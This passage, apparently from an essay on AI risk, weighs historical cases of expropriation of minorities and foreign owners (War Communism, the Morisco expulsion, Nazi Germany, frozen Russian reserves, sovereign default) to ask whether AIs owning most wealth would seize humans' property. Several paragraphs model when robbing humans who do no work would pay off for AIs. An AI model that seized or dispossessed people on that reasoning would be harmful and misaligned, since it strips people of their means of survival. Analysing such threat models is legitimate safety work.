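| Minority | Could the ruler replace it? | How visible was its wealth? | Ruler's need for money | Limits on the ruler | Popular hostility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's Jews, 1241–1290 | Yes, with other taxes | Very; officials listed every loan | High | Growing, but Jews had no voice in parliament | High | Crushing taxes, then expulsion |
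| Turkey's non-Muslims, 1942 | Poorly, but the government wanted to | Businesses visible, incomes guessed | High | Weak | High | Heavy losses, many firms closed |
| Uganda's Asians, 1972 | Poorly, but Amin went ahead | Very | High, mainly for the army | Almost none | High | Expulsion and loss of property |
| Kenya's Asians, from 1967 | Partly | Very | Moderate | Moderate | High | Many noncitizens left, most citizens kept their businesses |
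| Malaysia's Chinese, after 1969 | Not soon | Very | Moderate, eased by growth | Moderate; a Chinese party shared power | High, with deadly riots | Quotas, but most property kept |

In all five cases the minority was visibly wealthy and faced strong hostility, so neither factor can explain why some minorities kept their property. The rulers who took the most were short of money, and none of their victims had a share in power. Kenya and Malaysia had less urgent needs and could satisfy some of the majority's demands without taking everything. But five cases are too few to tell which of these differences mattered most, particularly since a ruler who shares power with a minority may also be better at avoiding a financial crisis.

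Choosing cases by how well known they are makes the problem worse. An expulsion produces decrees, refugees and lawsuits, while a minority that lives quietly and pays ordinary taxes leaves historians much less to write about. India's Parsis and Thailand's Chinese have long included some of the richest families in their countries, but they appear in books about expropriation far less often than minorities that lost their property. If nine in ten of the minorities that lost their property had faced strong hostility, but so had nine in ten of those that kept it, there would be little evidence that hostility raised the risk of expropriation.

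The records that Anderson and colleagues used are more helpful because they include the quiet periods. In about 98 of every 100 five-year periods, a city's Jewish community suffered no recorded expulsion or pogrom, so most people looking back over the previous few years would have had good reason to feel safe. But if the risk stayed at 2 percent in every period, the chance of at least one expulsion or pogrom would be about 33 percent over a century and 55 percent over two centuries. Malaysia's Chinese have kept most of their property for a little over fifty years since the riots. At a risk of 2 percent per five-year period, about four communities in five would have got through fifty years unharmed.

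## What mass expropriation costs the party that carries it out

After the Turkish government drove many non-Muslim merchants out of business in 1942, weaker firms took their place, so the country lost something even though the shops and warehouses were still standing. A stronger party that takes property on a large scale can lose in three ways. The victims may stop working or take their skills elsewhere. The seizure may ruin property through fighting, or through neglect while nobody is sure who is in charge. Owners who still have their property may fear that they are next, and so work and invest less.

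If the expropriating party has no use for its victims' work, it loses nothing when they stop working. Only the destruction and loss of confidence that expropriation causes can then deter it.

### When the losses outweigh the gain

Suppose the victims own a share *h* of all wealth and the takers own the rest. Let *w* be the loss from the victims' missing work, *d* the loss from destruction and *c* the loss from shaken confidence, each as a share of all wealth. The takers start with 1 − *h*. Afterwards they own everything, but it is worth only 1 − *w* − *d* − *c*. They come out ahead if

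*w* + *d* + *c* < *h*.

If the victims own 10 percent of all wealth and the three losses are 6, 2 and 3 percent, the takers lose 11 percent to gain 10. If machines can do the victims' work just as well, the 6 percent loss disappears, the total falls to 5 percent, and the takers profit.

In most historical cases the victims worked, often harder or more skillfully than their neighbors. If output falls by a tenth after an expulsion, the loss of their work may explain the whole fall. In that case, we can't infer from it how robbing people who did no work would turn out.

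### Russia under War Communism

Assadi's main evidence that attacks on property ruin an economy is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921. They nationalized industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. Assadi notes that their 1919 platform promised steps toward abolishing money, and that Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that within six months socialism would rule and Russia would be the greatest state in the world.

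Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimated national income instead. They gathered production records for nine farm products and sixty industrial ones, along with figures for transport, construction and the army, and valued everything at 1913 prices. To make the years comparable, they used the territory that later became the Soviet Union for all of them. The table gives their results as percentages of the 1913 level.

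| Year | Income per head | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 77 | 73 | 78 | 80 |
| 1918 | 47 | 31 | 73 | 61 |
| 1919 | 40 | 17 | 49 | 53 |
| 1920 | 41 | 17 | 44 | 50 |
| 1921 | 37 | 16 | 49 | 45 |
| 1924/25 | 79 | 63 | 83 | 99 |

Russia was at war for nearly all of the period before the recovery, so the effects of war are hard to separate from those of confiscation. Markevich and Harrison point to the timing. Income fell fastest in 1918, before the Red and White armies fought hardest in 1919. As the fighting died down, income stayed at around 40 percent of its prewar level. It began to recover only in 1922, after the government decided to allow markets and small private businesses again.

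The fall was also worst in the sectors the state nationalized. Between 1917 and 1918, output fell by 57 percent in large-scale industry but only 6 percent in small-scale industry. Markevich and Harrison conclude that the confiscations and rule by decree probably did more damage than the fighting.

This is good evidence, but the records are poor for the whole civil war and poorest for 1918, the year the argument depends on most. Part of that year's fall in national income came from the end of the old army, whose services count toward the total. Excluding those services, income per head still fell by a third. Transport output also fell by nearly three-quarters that year. Large factories needed railways more than village workshops did, so some would have run short of fuel and materials under any owner.

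Other countries' wars give a rough idea of how much damage fighting can do without such a policy. Spain's output fell by a little more than a quarter during its civil war of the 1930s, and the average civil war since 1945 has done far less harm than Russia's. But production in the Confederate states also fell by about half during the American Civil War, and they had no program like War Communism. The collapse of a state can also reduce incomes without much fighting. When the Soviet Union broke up, average incomes in Russia fell, and by 1998 they were down by about two-fifths, according to official figures, even though the government was handing property to private owners. Markevich and Harrison think those figures exaggerate the decline in welfare, since consumers no longer faced severe shortages. Even so, the state's collapse in 1917 probably caused some of what happened in 1918.

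Even if confiscation caused most of the fall, its victims' lost work could explain much of that fall. The peasants are the clearest example. Like the humans in Thompson's last case, they had no reason to grow more than they needed once the state's brigades took whatever grain their households did not eat. Markevich and Harrison describe a deadly game between farmers and officials over how much food the villages were hiding. It ended in the famine of 1921, after three very bad harvests in a row that were partly due to the weather.

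The Bolsheviks seized the large factories first, so the owners of small workshops come closest to a group whose property was left alone. If the seizures had terrified other owners, the workshops should have cut back at once, but they hardly did in 1918. Their output fell by a third in 1919. The owners may have become frightened by then, or they may have run out of materials and customers, and the figures don't show which.

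War Communism also differs from the case Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, in which those who are robbed are separate from those who are spared. It threatened factory owners, traders and peasants alike, in a country where most people were peasants, so hardly any producer could feel sure of being spared. It is therefore strong evidence that a government cannot rob most of the people who feed and supply it without heavy losses, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the victims are a small group that does no work.

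The Bolsheviks lost a great deal, but they won the civil war and stayed in power, and other people suffered the worst of the harm. Markevich and Harrison estimate that from 1914 to 1923 war, hunger and disease killed about 13 million more people than would have died in peacetime, only one in eight of them as soldiers in the First World War. Much of the economic damage proved reversible. By 1927/28, six or seven years after the government changed its policies, income per head had regained 97 percent of its 1913 level. But that was still about a quarter below where it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-1913 rate of 1.74 percent a year.

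### A second taking, by a stronger state

From 1929 Stalin's government took the peasants' land and animals and forced them into collective farms. It stripped the countryside of grain, and between 5.5 and 6.5 million people died early in the famine that followed. According to Markevich and Harrison, national income did not collapse as it had in 1918, though a reader of Assadi might expect it to. Productivity fell on the farms and in industry, so total output did not rise at first, but the state kept production going.

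They attribute the difference to the condition of the state. It had fallen apart in 1918, but in the 1930s it could still keep soldiers and industrial workers alive with food taken from peasants, who starved. It needed the peasants' confidence less because it could force them to work and let them bear the losses.

The economy then grew quickly. Average incomes rose by about 75 percent between 1904 and 1939, with three-quarters of that rise coming from 1933 to 1937. Markevich and Harrison are not impressed by this growth because it did little more than return the country to its pre-1913 trend after two decades of disasters, including collectivization itself. Still, the growth poses a problem for Assadi's claim that all functional complex economies depend on secure property rights. He correctly says that the Soviet Union accepted limited property rights after War Communism, but the peasants'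 hold on their land in 1929 was very insecure.

The comparison suggests that a powerful and well-organized taker can limit its own losses. AIs with no use for human labor would not even need to force people to work. But they would depend on other AIs, which might be much harder to coerce than Stalin's peasants were.

### The Moriscos and the empty villages

Spain's Moriscos were Muslims who had converted to Christianity, and their descendants. Spanish officials suspected them of helping North African pirates and feared that they would side with the Ottoman Empire. In 1609 King Philip III decided to expel them, and by 1614 around 300,000 had gone, most within a few months. Few resisted, so fighting destroyed much less than it did in Russia. The Moriscos had made up about a third of the population of the kingdom of Valencia.

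Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, studied the districts where Moriscos had lived. Population and output both fell sharply there, but output per head rose. Thomas Malthus's theory of population would predict this, because the people who remained or moved in had more land each.

Expelling families can reduce a district's total output while raising output per family. Suppose output rises with the square root of the number of families working the land, so that 100 families produce 100 units. If 36 families leave, the other 64 produce 80 units. Total output falls by a fifth, but output per family rises from 1 to 1.25. In Malthus's theory, better-fed families then have more surviving children, until the land is as crowded as before and the extra income is gone. Chaney and Hornbeck found that this took far longer than expected in former Morisco districts,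 which still differed from others as late as 1786.

They suggest that harsh local institutions may be part of the reason. Lords controlled many of these villages, and the new Christian settlers came on severe terms. In the example, a lord who took a fifth of the crop would have received 20 before the expulsion and 16 after it. If he raised his share to two-fifths, he could collect 32 from the new settlers. Each family would then keep 0.75, less than the 0.8 each kept when the village was full.

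That may explain a finding that seems to contradict theirs. *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l'expulsion des Morisques d'Espagne* (Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche, 2020) uses parish registers to compare five resettled villages with three neighboring villages where no Moriscos had lived. People in the resettled villages married younger and had more children, but more of them also moved away, and their wills show they were poorer. Villagers can be poorer even where output per head is higher if someone else takes enough of it. The two studies also looked at different sets of places, so they may not conflict.

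The king decided to expel the Moriscos, but lords in Valencia lost their tenants and had to find new ones. The effects on the villages lasted for centuries. In *Local institutions and human capital formation in pre-industrial societies*, Beltrán Tapia, Díez-Minguela and colleagues (2023) compared 570 Valencian municipalities and found that male literacy in 1860 was lower where Moriscos had once lived, even compared with other places under lords. The gap had disappeared by 1900, after a law of 1857 required towns to provide public schools.

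All three studies compare former Morisco places with others in the same region or country, so they can show what a district loses when its farmers leave, but not whether the expulsion frightened Old Christians, the people of longstanding Christian descent. Fear that spread everywhere would have lowered output in both kinds of district and left the difference between them unchanged. However, Old Christians were willing to settle on the empty land, which they would hardly have done if they had expected to be expelled next.

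### German firms that lost managers, and firms that lost owners

The victims in Russia and Spain were mostly people who did the work themselves. Nazi Germany is a rare case in which losing the people who ran companies can be compared with losing people who only owned part of them.

*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) uses the names of people in about 30,000 senior positions at 655 companies listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange. In 1932 people of Jewish origin held 15.8 percent of these positions, though Jews were only 0.8 percent of the population. About a third of them had lost their positions by the end of 1933, and almost all had by 1938. No law forced private companies to dismiss them before 1938, but antisemitism after Hitler took power drove them out.

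Some companies therefore lost many of their managers and others lost none. Huber and colleagues compared how their share prices changed after January 1933. The average company that had employed Jewish managers lost 22 percent of its senior managers, and its share price fell by about 10 percent relative to companies that had employed none. The gap lasted until at least 1943, when their data end. The companies that lost managers also paid lower dividends and earned less profit on their assets.

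The size of the loss depended on who left. Where Jews had been more than four-fifths of a company's university-educated managers, its shares lost almost half their value relative to those of unaffected companies. Where they had been less than a fifth, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. A company also lost value if the departing managers had provided most of the company's links to other firms. The managers' years of experience seem to have made little difference once education and connections were taken into account.

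Huber and colleagues checked whether persecution of the companies themselves could explain the result. They looked separately at 171 companies that the regime favored, because their managers had supported the Nazis or because the government had given them forced laborers. The effect was at least as large for these companies, so even companies the regime favored were harmed by losing people they could not replace.

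A company that lost all its managers would have lost about 36.9 percent of its value. On average, 14 percent of managers were Jewish, so the average company lost about 5.2 percent. All the companies together had been worth 20.1 billion Reichsmarks, so they lost 1.04 billion, or 1.8 percent of Germany's annual output. This leaves out smaller businesses, lower-ranking employees, universities and hospitals, so the full loss was certainly larger. But by 1939 the government was spending about 30 billion Reichsmarks a year on arms, so a loss of this size was unlikely to stop it.

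By contrast, Huber and colleagues found no drop in share prices associated with having Jewish individuals or banks as large shareholders, and another study of Jewish shareholders found none either. According to historians Huber and colleagues cite, these shareholders generally could not sell, and the state mostly seized their holdings and passed them on whole. It made little difference to the company who received the dividends, and the share prices suggest that investors did not fear for companies whose owners were being robbed.

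The share prices of companies that the public regarded as Jewish, such as the department store chain Leonhard Tietz, followed a similar pattern. At first the regime spared the large ones because it wanted to reduce unemployment. Their shares held steady until early 1935, fell as the government began to target them, and reached their lowest point in 1939. By 1943, when non-Jews had taken over all of them, the prices had fully recovered. Investors apparently marked these companies down because of who owned them, and did not expect the state to take them again once the owners had changed.

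Huber and colleagues also tested whether the dismissals affected companies that had never employed a Jewish manager. These companies did slightly worse if others in their industry or region had lost many managers, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Any fear that spread mainly to companies in the same industry or region was therefore small.

This study could not detect a fear that affected every company equally, because Huber and colleagues controlled for anything that moved all share prices together at a given date, such as the recovery from the Depression. If the persecution had made every German share worth 5 percent less, their method would have removed that fall too. Investors, like the industrialists, could not easily move their money abroad, so their willingness to hold shares is only modest evidence that they felt safe.

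### Who bears the cost

The party that takes the property does not always suffer the whole loss. Suppose a ruler collects a fifth of his country's income in taxes. He can seize property worth 15 to him, but doing so will reduce national income by 5 a year from now on. At a discount factor of 0.9, the country's loss is equivalent to 50 today. The ruler's share of that loss is a fifth, or 10, so he gains 5 from the seizure. If he collected half of national income, his share would be 25 and he would leave the property alone. This is Olson's encompassing interest, applied here to the loss from frightening or driving away producers.

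Idi Amin had unusually strong financial reasons to leave Uganda's Asians alone. Huber and colleagues repeat a BBC report that Asians owned 90 percent of the country's businesses and paid 90 percent of its taxes. These figures are probably not exact, but if they are close, Amin put almost all of his government's tax revenue at risk by expropriating them. If the new owners had earned half as much taxable profit as the old ones, nearly half of that revenue would have disappeared. He would have risked much less by taking land from people who only collected rent, because tenants could have kept paying rent to someone else.

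If AIs came to own nearly everything, they would together bear nearly all of any damage to the economy, which should make them careful as a group. But a single AI might be less careful, because if it owned 1 percent of the economy, it would bear only about 1 percent of the damage from a robbery whose proceeds it kept. The others would then need a way to stop it and would have good reason to look for one.

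### Would robbing people who do no work wreck confidence?

For humans who live entirely off their property, Assadi accepts that *w* would be zero but expects *c* to be large. The Russian and German cases suggest very different values for *c*.

Between 1917 and 1921 Russia's national income fell by more than half. If robbing humans halved the value of all property, AIs would lose by it unless humans owned more than half of everything. But much of Russia's loss came from the victims no longer working and from the collapse of the state, and neither would follow from robbing idle humans in an orderly economy of AIs. Assadi's claim depends on the size of the rest of the loss, which is unknown.

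In the German case, the companies whose shareholders were robbed suffered no measurable loss. If there were no other costs, *c* would be close to zero, and robbing people who do no work would be profitable even if they owned very little. These shareholders are the closest match in these studies to Assadi's retired humans, since a company could carry on without them. The evidence is against Assadi here, but it comes from one country, over a few years, under a government that had announced whom it would rob and could punish investors for showing alarm. It also would not reveal a loss of confidence that affected every company equally.

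None of these studies shows that fear cost untouched owners as much as 10 percent, the loss needed to protect humans who held a tenth of all wealth. If humans held only 0.1 percent, a loss just above 0.1 percent would be enough. No study of share prices or harvests could detect a change that small, so Assadi could still be right about humans who own very little.

Some of his other examples fit Olson's theory better than his own. He points out that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that neither the Mongols nor the Spanish conquistadors took everything from the peoples they conquered. But those peoples farmed, traded and paid taxes or tribute, so their conquerors had reason to leave them something even if taking everything would not have shaken anyone else's confidence.

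The United States had made treaties with the Cherokees, and many of them had taken up the settled farming that President Jefferson wanted them to adopt. Andrew Jackson's administration nevertheless took their land and forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that other tribes then found American offers much harder to believe, which made later wars worse and more expensive. He doesn't estimate the added costs, so his account doesn't show whether they outweighed the value of the land the settlers gained.

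If he is right, other tribes lost confidence because they had good reason to think they could be treated as the Cherokees were. American landowners had little reason to think so, and he does not claim that they stopped farming or investing. The government's bad faith hurt it because it still had to deal with tribes it had not yet dispossessed, and they could fight. AIs that robbed some humans and still needed something from the others would face the same difficulty, but AIs that robbed all humans at once would not, because they would have no humans left to negotiate with.

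## Why states hold back from seizing foreign assets they could take

Andrew Jackson's administration could take the Cherokees' land because nobody outside the United States would stop or punish it. A government that wants to seize foreigners' property today may have to answer to foreign courts, treaty partners and investors whose money it still needs. If a shared legal order restrains parties able to take property, it should restrain such a government.

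### Russia's money in Brussels

A central bank keeps reserves, mostly foreign bonds and deposits, to support its currency and pay for imports in a crisis. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves. Meduza's *Euroclear rejects Moscow ruling seeking massive damages keeps Russian assets frozen* (2026) puts Russian assets frozen abroad at €260 billion. According to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026), about €210 billion of Russian state assets are in the European Union. Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and governments, has about €185 billion of that.

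According to Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026), Euroclear may not pass Moscow the interest and repayments from Russia's bonds, so it invests the cash. The EU has taken most of the resulting profit, about €8 billion since July 2024, to support Ukraine. It has not taken the capital, which Russia still owns but cannot spend.

Many politicians wanted to go further and give the capital to Ukraine. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in April 2024 that she had seen four schemes for getting around what many lawyers considered a very serious legal obstacle. Kommersant's *Глава ЕЦБ* (2024) reports her warning that moving from freezing assets to confiscating them could break the international order that Europe wanted Russia to respect.

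In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out three ways to finance Ukraine for the next two years: grants from member states, joint borrowing, and a loan based on the Russian cash (European Pravda, *European Commission develops three 2026-27 financing options for Ukraine*, 2025). By December it had narrowed these to joint borrowing and the loan (European Commission, *Commission unveils two solutions to support Ukraine's financing needs in 2026-2027*, 2025). Under the "Reparations Loan", Euroclear would lend the cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear, so supporters could say that nobody had confiscated anything.

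That claim worried Belgium. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) show that sanctioned Russian assets, including some that belonged to private owners, made up €202 billion of its bank's €241 billion balance sheet at the end of June. The whole Euroclear group had core capital of about €9.2 billion. If someone took the Russian cash and left Euroclear owing it, Euroclear would lose about 22 times that capital. Under the loan, Euroclear would have a claim on the EU in place of the cash, but it might need the cash at once if a court ordered it to pay Russia or a peace agreement lifted the sanctions. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, wanted the other member states to guarantee that cash without limit, and they would not.

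EU leaders met on December 18, 2025, and chose to borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine. IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025) attributes the failure of the other plan, the Reparations Loan, above all to Belgian resistance. In a text published by the European Council (2025), 25 of the 27 leaders told officials to keep working on that plan. They also said that the assets would stay frozen until Ukraine received reparations, and that the EU reserved the right to use them to repay the €90 billion.

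The proposal came back in August 2026, when a group of foreign ministers asked for another look at the assets as Ukraine's needs grew. Blackburn (2026), in *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure*, reports that the ministers accepted in their letter that no single state should bear undue financial risk. The Commission then considered moving the money to a separate entity, among other options, according to The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026). Campaigners for a similar plan want a new EU body to take over both the assets and the debt to Russia. Edwin De Pauw, a managing director at Euroclear, doubted that this would free the company, because Russia could still ask courts in other countries to enforce judgments against it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Euroclear warnt vor Zugriff auf russische Milliarden* (2026).

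On November 18 the Commission proposed up to €45 billion more in joint borrowing for 2027. Leaders failed to agree on that too at a summit on November 27, mainly because they could not settle who would guarantee it, and planned to try again in mid-December. The United States had meanwhile suggested unfreezing some of the Russian money to revive ceasefire talks. The EU had still not taken the capital, more than four and a half years after freezing it.

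### Confidence, liability and retaliation

Europeans who opposed using the money gave several reasons, and only some of them support the idea that a robbery frightens other owners.

Fear of losing confidence is the closest to Assadi's argument. Other central banks keep reserves in euros and might move them if they thought they could lose the money over a political quarrel. According to The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026), De Pauw told the Parliament in November 2026 that market participants had asked about Europe's commitment to the rule of law. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell European bonds if Western governments seized Russia's reserves, though the Saudi finance ministry denied making threats. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year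 from 2022 to 2024, about twice their usual amount in the decade before, and gold in a country's own vaults is hard for anyone else to freeze.

Clients have not fled Euroclear, however. It held €46 trillion of assets in September 2026, more than ever, after four years of the freeze and two years in which the EU took the profits. This is weak evidence of how clients would react if the EU took the capital. The EU could lose by taking it even if hardly anyone left. Euro-area governments owe roughly €14 trillion, so if lenders asked for just 0.1 percentage points more interest, this would eventually cost €14 billion a year. At that rate, the extra interest would exceed €185 billion in a little over thirteen years. Nobody could reliably distinguish so small a change from ordinary movements in interest rates. A party that owes or owns a great deal therefore has to worry about even very small losses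 of confidence if it seizes assets, as in Assadi's case of humans who hold only a tiny share of all wealth.

A separate worry is who would pay if a court found the taking unlawful. International law generally protects a central bank's property abroad from seizure. Belgium also feared claims under an investment treaty that it and Luxembourg had signed with the Soviet Union in 1989. Firestone (2026), in *Belgium’s ‘Golden Goose’ Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine*, argues that the one legal way to take Russia's money is to transfer it to pay down the reparations Russia owes. No court has tested this on anything like the same scale. The other member states refused to give Belgium an unlimited guarantee, which suggests that they saw a real risk of having to pay, since the guarantee would have seemed cheap if they had been sure of the law.

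Vladimir Putin said the threat of retaliation had stopped the EU from seizing Russian assets, according to Reuters' *Ukraine welcomes EUR90bn EU loan despite lack of deal on Russian assets* (2025). Russia can hurt European owners. The Kyiv Independent's *The EU loophole Russia is using to free its oligarchs from sanctions* (2026) reports that Russia seized $3 billion from Europeans' accounts in 2024 and took another €2.1 billion from Austria's Raiffeisen Bank in January 2026. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the Russian central bank about €200 billion. Russia did all this while the EU was only freezing its assets. A seizure could provoke more retaliation, but Russia can take only what is still within its reach, and EU rules sometimes let the victims recover their losses from frozen Russian accounts.

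Of the three, liability best explains what happened in December 2025. The Commission and Germany had pushed for the loan, so fear for the euro had not deterred them. Belgium, which would have faced the claims, opposed it most strongly, though Italy, Bulgaria and Malta also wanted other options explored. In the earlier example of an AI that owned 1 percent of the economy, the robber kept the proceeds and left others to bear most of the damage. Here Belgium would have borne an unusual share of the risk while Ukraine and taxpayers across the EU benefited, and it had a say in the decision. The leaders could also still borrow. Calls to use the assets grew again when further borrowing became difficult, much as medieval kings turned on their lenders when they ran short of money.

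### Weaker states' reserves

The EU is the stronger party where this money is concerned, but Russia has nuclear weapons, hires lawyers around the world and controls property that Europeans would like to get back. It is therefore impossible to tell from this case how much of the EU's restraint was due to law and how much to Russia's power. Still, for years the EU did not confiscate the capital, even though it badly needed the money and regarded Russia as a dangerous aggressor.

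States that cannot retaliate are a better test. In March 2003, as American troops invaded Iraq, President George W. Bush confiscated about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money that American banks had kept frozen since 1990. His administration spent it in Iraq, and other governments did not abandon the dollar. They may have seen seizing an enemy's money in wartime as a special case, as onlookers did when Sigismund broke his promise to a heretic.

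Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion in New York when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The United States froze the money and later moved half of it into a Swiss fund that the Taliban did not control. Families of people killed in the September 11 attacks, who held court judgments against the Taliban, asked for the other half. In February 2023 a federal judge refused, partly because American law protects a foreign central bank's property. The law helped stop private creditors from taking the money of one of the weakest states in the world, but it did not return the money to Kabul.

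These cases are less reassuring for owners who live off their property than for those who care only about title. Unlike the Russian central bank, which can wait for a peace agreement, a retired person cannot go long without spending their savings or collecting the interest, even if the savings are legally safe.

### Counting expropriated companies

A company that builds a factory abroad has no army, and the host government controls the land it stands on. In a 1984 article, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted how often governments of developing countries seized foreign businesses. He treated all the firms a government took in one industry in one year as a single "act". He found about 560 acts between 1960 and 1979, roughly 140 in the 1960s and 420 in the 1970s, with a peak of 83 in 1975.

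Expropriation then fell to almost nothing. Michael Minor (1994) extended the count and found fewer than twenty acts from 1980 to 1992, and none after 1986. Christopher Hajzler (2012) extended it to 2006 and found that expropriation had returned, though far below the level of the 1970s, and that oil and mining made up much of it. Prominent cases since then include Niger's 2025 nationalization of a uranium mine that the French company Orano had operated.

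Investment treaties can't have caused most of the decline in expropriation, because governments signed most of them after it had already become rare. The United Nations trade body UNCTAD counted only 385 such treaties between pairs of countries at the end of the 1980s, and 1,857 ten years later. Governments have now signed thousands of investment treaties, many of which let a foreign company take its host government to international arbitration, and these may have helped to keep expropriation rare.

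Kobrin argued that governments had learned to tax and regulate foreign companies well enough to get what they wanted without owning them. Many had also run out of obvious targets, since the main oil exporters had taken control of their oil by the late 1970s. After the debt crisis of 1982, when Mexico and many other countries could not pay foreign banks, they needed new investors and had little money to run nationalized firms. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin later found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil companies when limits on the government were weak and when oil prices were high, which made the companies' property worth more to whoever seized it.

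If Kobrin is right, the low counts overstate how well owners have done, because they leave out cases such as a government raising a mine's taxes until its owner earns nothing. Newer figures on lawsuits give some idea of what is missing. UNCTAD knew of 1,332 arbitration cases that investors had brought against governments by the end of 2023. That total is not a count of expropriations, because most of the cases concern cancelled permits, changed taxes or broken contracts rather than forcible seizure, and investors lose many of them.

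### The bargain after the mine is built

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why companies are so exposed. Before a company invests, it can take its money elsewhere, so a government that wants a mine has to offer good terms. Once the mine is there, the company cannot move it, the ore is known to be worth digging, and local people have learned how to run the mine. The government then asks for more, which Vernon called an obsolescing bargain.

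Suppose a mine costs 100 to build and will earn 25 a year, after running costs, for ten years, or 250 in all if we ignore the preference for having money sooner. The company needs at least 100 of that, so it will not build if it expects a tax above 60 percent. Once it has built the mine, it could get only 20 by selling the equipment and leaving, so it will stay as long as it keeps 20. The government can then raise the tax from 60 to 92 percent and collect an extra 80. The company would not have built the mine if it had foreseen this.

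A government may still keep its promise on one mine so that investors will build the next. In the example, a second mine taxed at 60 percent would bring in 150. If the government expects to lose that mine by raising the tax on the first, it would give up 150 to gain 80, so it does better to leave the tax alone unless it is very impatient. But Wellhausen found that investors from other countries may not be deterred, in which case someone else will build the second mine.

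Kobrin reported in 1987 that foreign manufacturers did not lose bargaining power over time the way mining companies did. A host country that seizes a car factory may lose access to new designs, parts and foreign dealers. The owner of a copper mine has less to withhold, because the country can easily sell the copper without the owner's help.

Some mining companies therefore tried to give lenders and customers a stake in protecting their investments. In the 1960s, the American company Kennecott sold the Chilean government a majority of El Teniente, its one big mine in Chile. It also signed long-term contracts with customers in Europe and Asia, and sold foreign banks the right to collect those customers' payments. When Chile nationalized its big copper mines in 1971, refusing to honor these arrangements would have upset lenders and customers in several countries. The political scientist Theodore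 Moran, who described Kennecott's strategy, thought it helped the company recover more than Anaconda, a rival that had made no such preparations.

People who live off income from land and buildings are like the owner of a finished mine, because they have already contributed what they had. Like Kennecott, they would need other parties who stood to lose from a seizure for protection.

### Why governments pay foreign lenders

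Lenders to foreign governments face a more extreme form of the problem Vernon described, because they hand over everything at the start and get back only a promise. A creditor can sue, but most of a government's property lies within its own borders, where foreign courts can't seize it. Broner, Martin and Ventura showed that foreign lenders may avoid losses from a default by selling their bonds to those of the borrowing country's citizens whom the government wants to pay, but that market can close. The usual explanation for why governments repay is that defaulting would make it hard to borrow again.

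Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1989 that this threat cannot sustain lending by itself. Suppose a country borrows to get through bad harvests. It owes 100 after a bad year, repays 40 in the next good year, and borrows the 40 again when the harvest fails. At 5 percent interest, it pays 45 in the good year, including 5 in interest. In the bad year it owes 3 in interest on the remaining 60, so the new loan leaves it with 37 to spend.

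Suppose the country defaults when it owes 100, and nobody ever lends to it again. In the good year it puts 40 in a foreign bank. When the harvest fails, it takes out 42, its deposit with interest. It has 5 more to spend in both the good year and the bad one, and it can repeat this forever. It no longer needs the lenders, so losing them is no punishment. Lenders who understand this will not lend unless they have some other hold on the country, such as the power to seize its exports or stop its trade credit through courts abroad.

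The argument assumes that a defaulting country can safely deposit its savings abroad. The country has to trust a foreign bank, and the bank has to keep its promise to a government that has just broken one. The freezing of Russia's reserves makes such deposits look less safe. The argument also implies that strong legal protection for central banks' deposits makes it easier for their governments to cheat their lenders. Other economists have shown that lending based on reputation can survive if banks are no more bound to keep their promises than countries are, or if a default damages trust in a government's other dealings. Assadi and his critics disagree about the second assumption.

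*Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), by Michael Tomz, examines how lenders treated governments over three centuries of borrowing. New borrowers paid higher interest than governments with a record of repayment, and the difference shrank as they built up their own records. A government that defaulted in a depression lost less standing with investors than one that defaulted when it could easily have paid, and one that kept paying through hard times gained standing. This fits Bayes' rule, because almost any government might default in a depression, so a default then is weak evidence that a government is unwilling to pay.

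Tomz also found little sign that fear of punishment explained repayment. In the 1930s Britain could have hurt Argentina badly, because Argentina relied heavily on selling it beef and grain. The United States had much less leverage, but Argentina paid its American bondholders as well as its British ones. Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier disagree about the period from 1870 to 1913. They found that creditor countries sometimes sent warships to defaulting countries or took over their customs revenue, and that investors then had more confidence in those countries' debts.

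Tomz's evidence shows that lenders reward a good record. This does not refute Bulow and Rogoff's logic, because that reward gives a government reason to repay only if it wants to keep borrowing and would find it hard to save enough instead. Many governments are in that position, because politicians who expect to lose the next election have little desire to leave large savings to their successors. A patient AI with ample savings would not be in that position, though it might still repay other AIs because it wanted to borrow from them again. Whether it repaid humans would then depend on whether those AIs cared about humans' losses.

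## Would honored property rights be enough for people to survive?

Even if AIs pay their debts to humans, honor every contract and never take anything without full compensation, people might not survive. A property right only stops others from taking what a person owns, and doesn't ensure that she can exchange it for enough food, warmth and space to stay alive. Hanson was more optimistic, and thought a modest income would let people live comfortably under these conditions.

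### How much wealth is enough

Suppose a woman has no wages and lives off wealth of *W*. It earns a return of *r* a year. At the end of each year she pays her living costs, which are *c* in the first year and then rise by *g* a year. After one year she has *W*(1 + *r*) − *c*. She can go on indefinitely only if her wealth grows at least as fast as her costs, so

*W*(1 + *r*) − *c* ≥ *W*(1 + *g*).

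This means that *r* must be greater than *g*, and that she needs

*W* ≥ *c*/(*r* − *g*).

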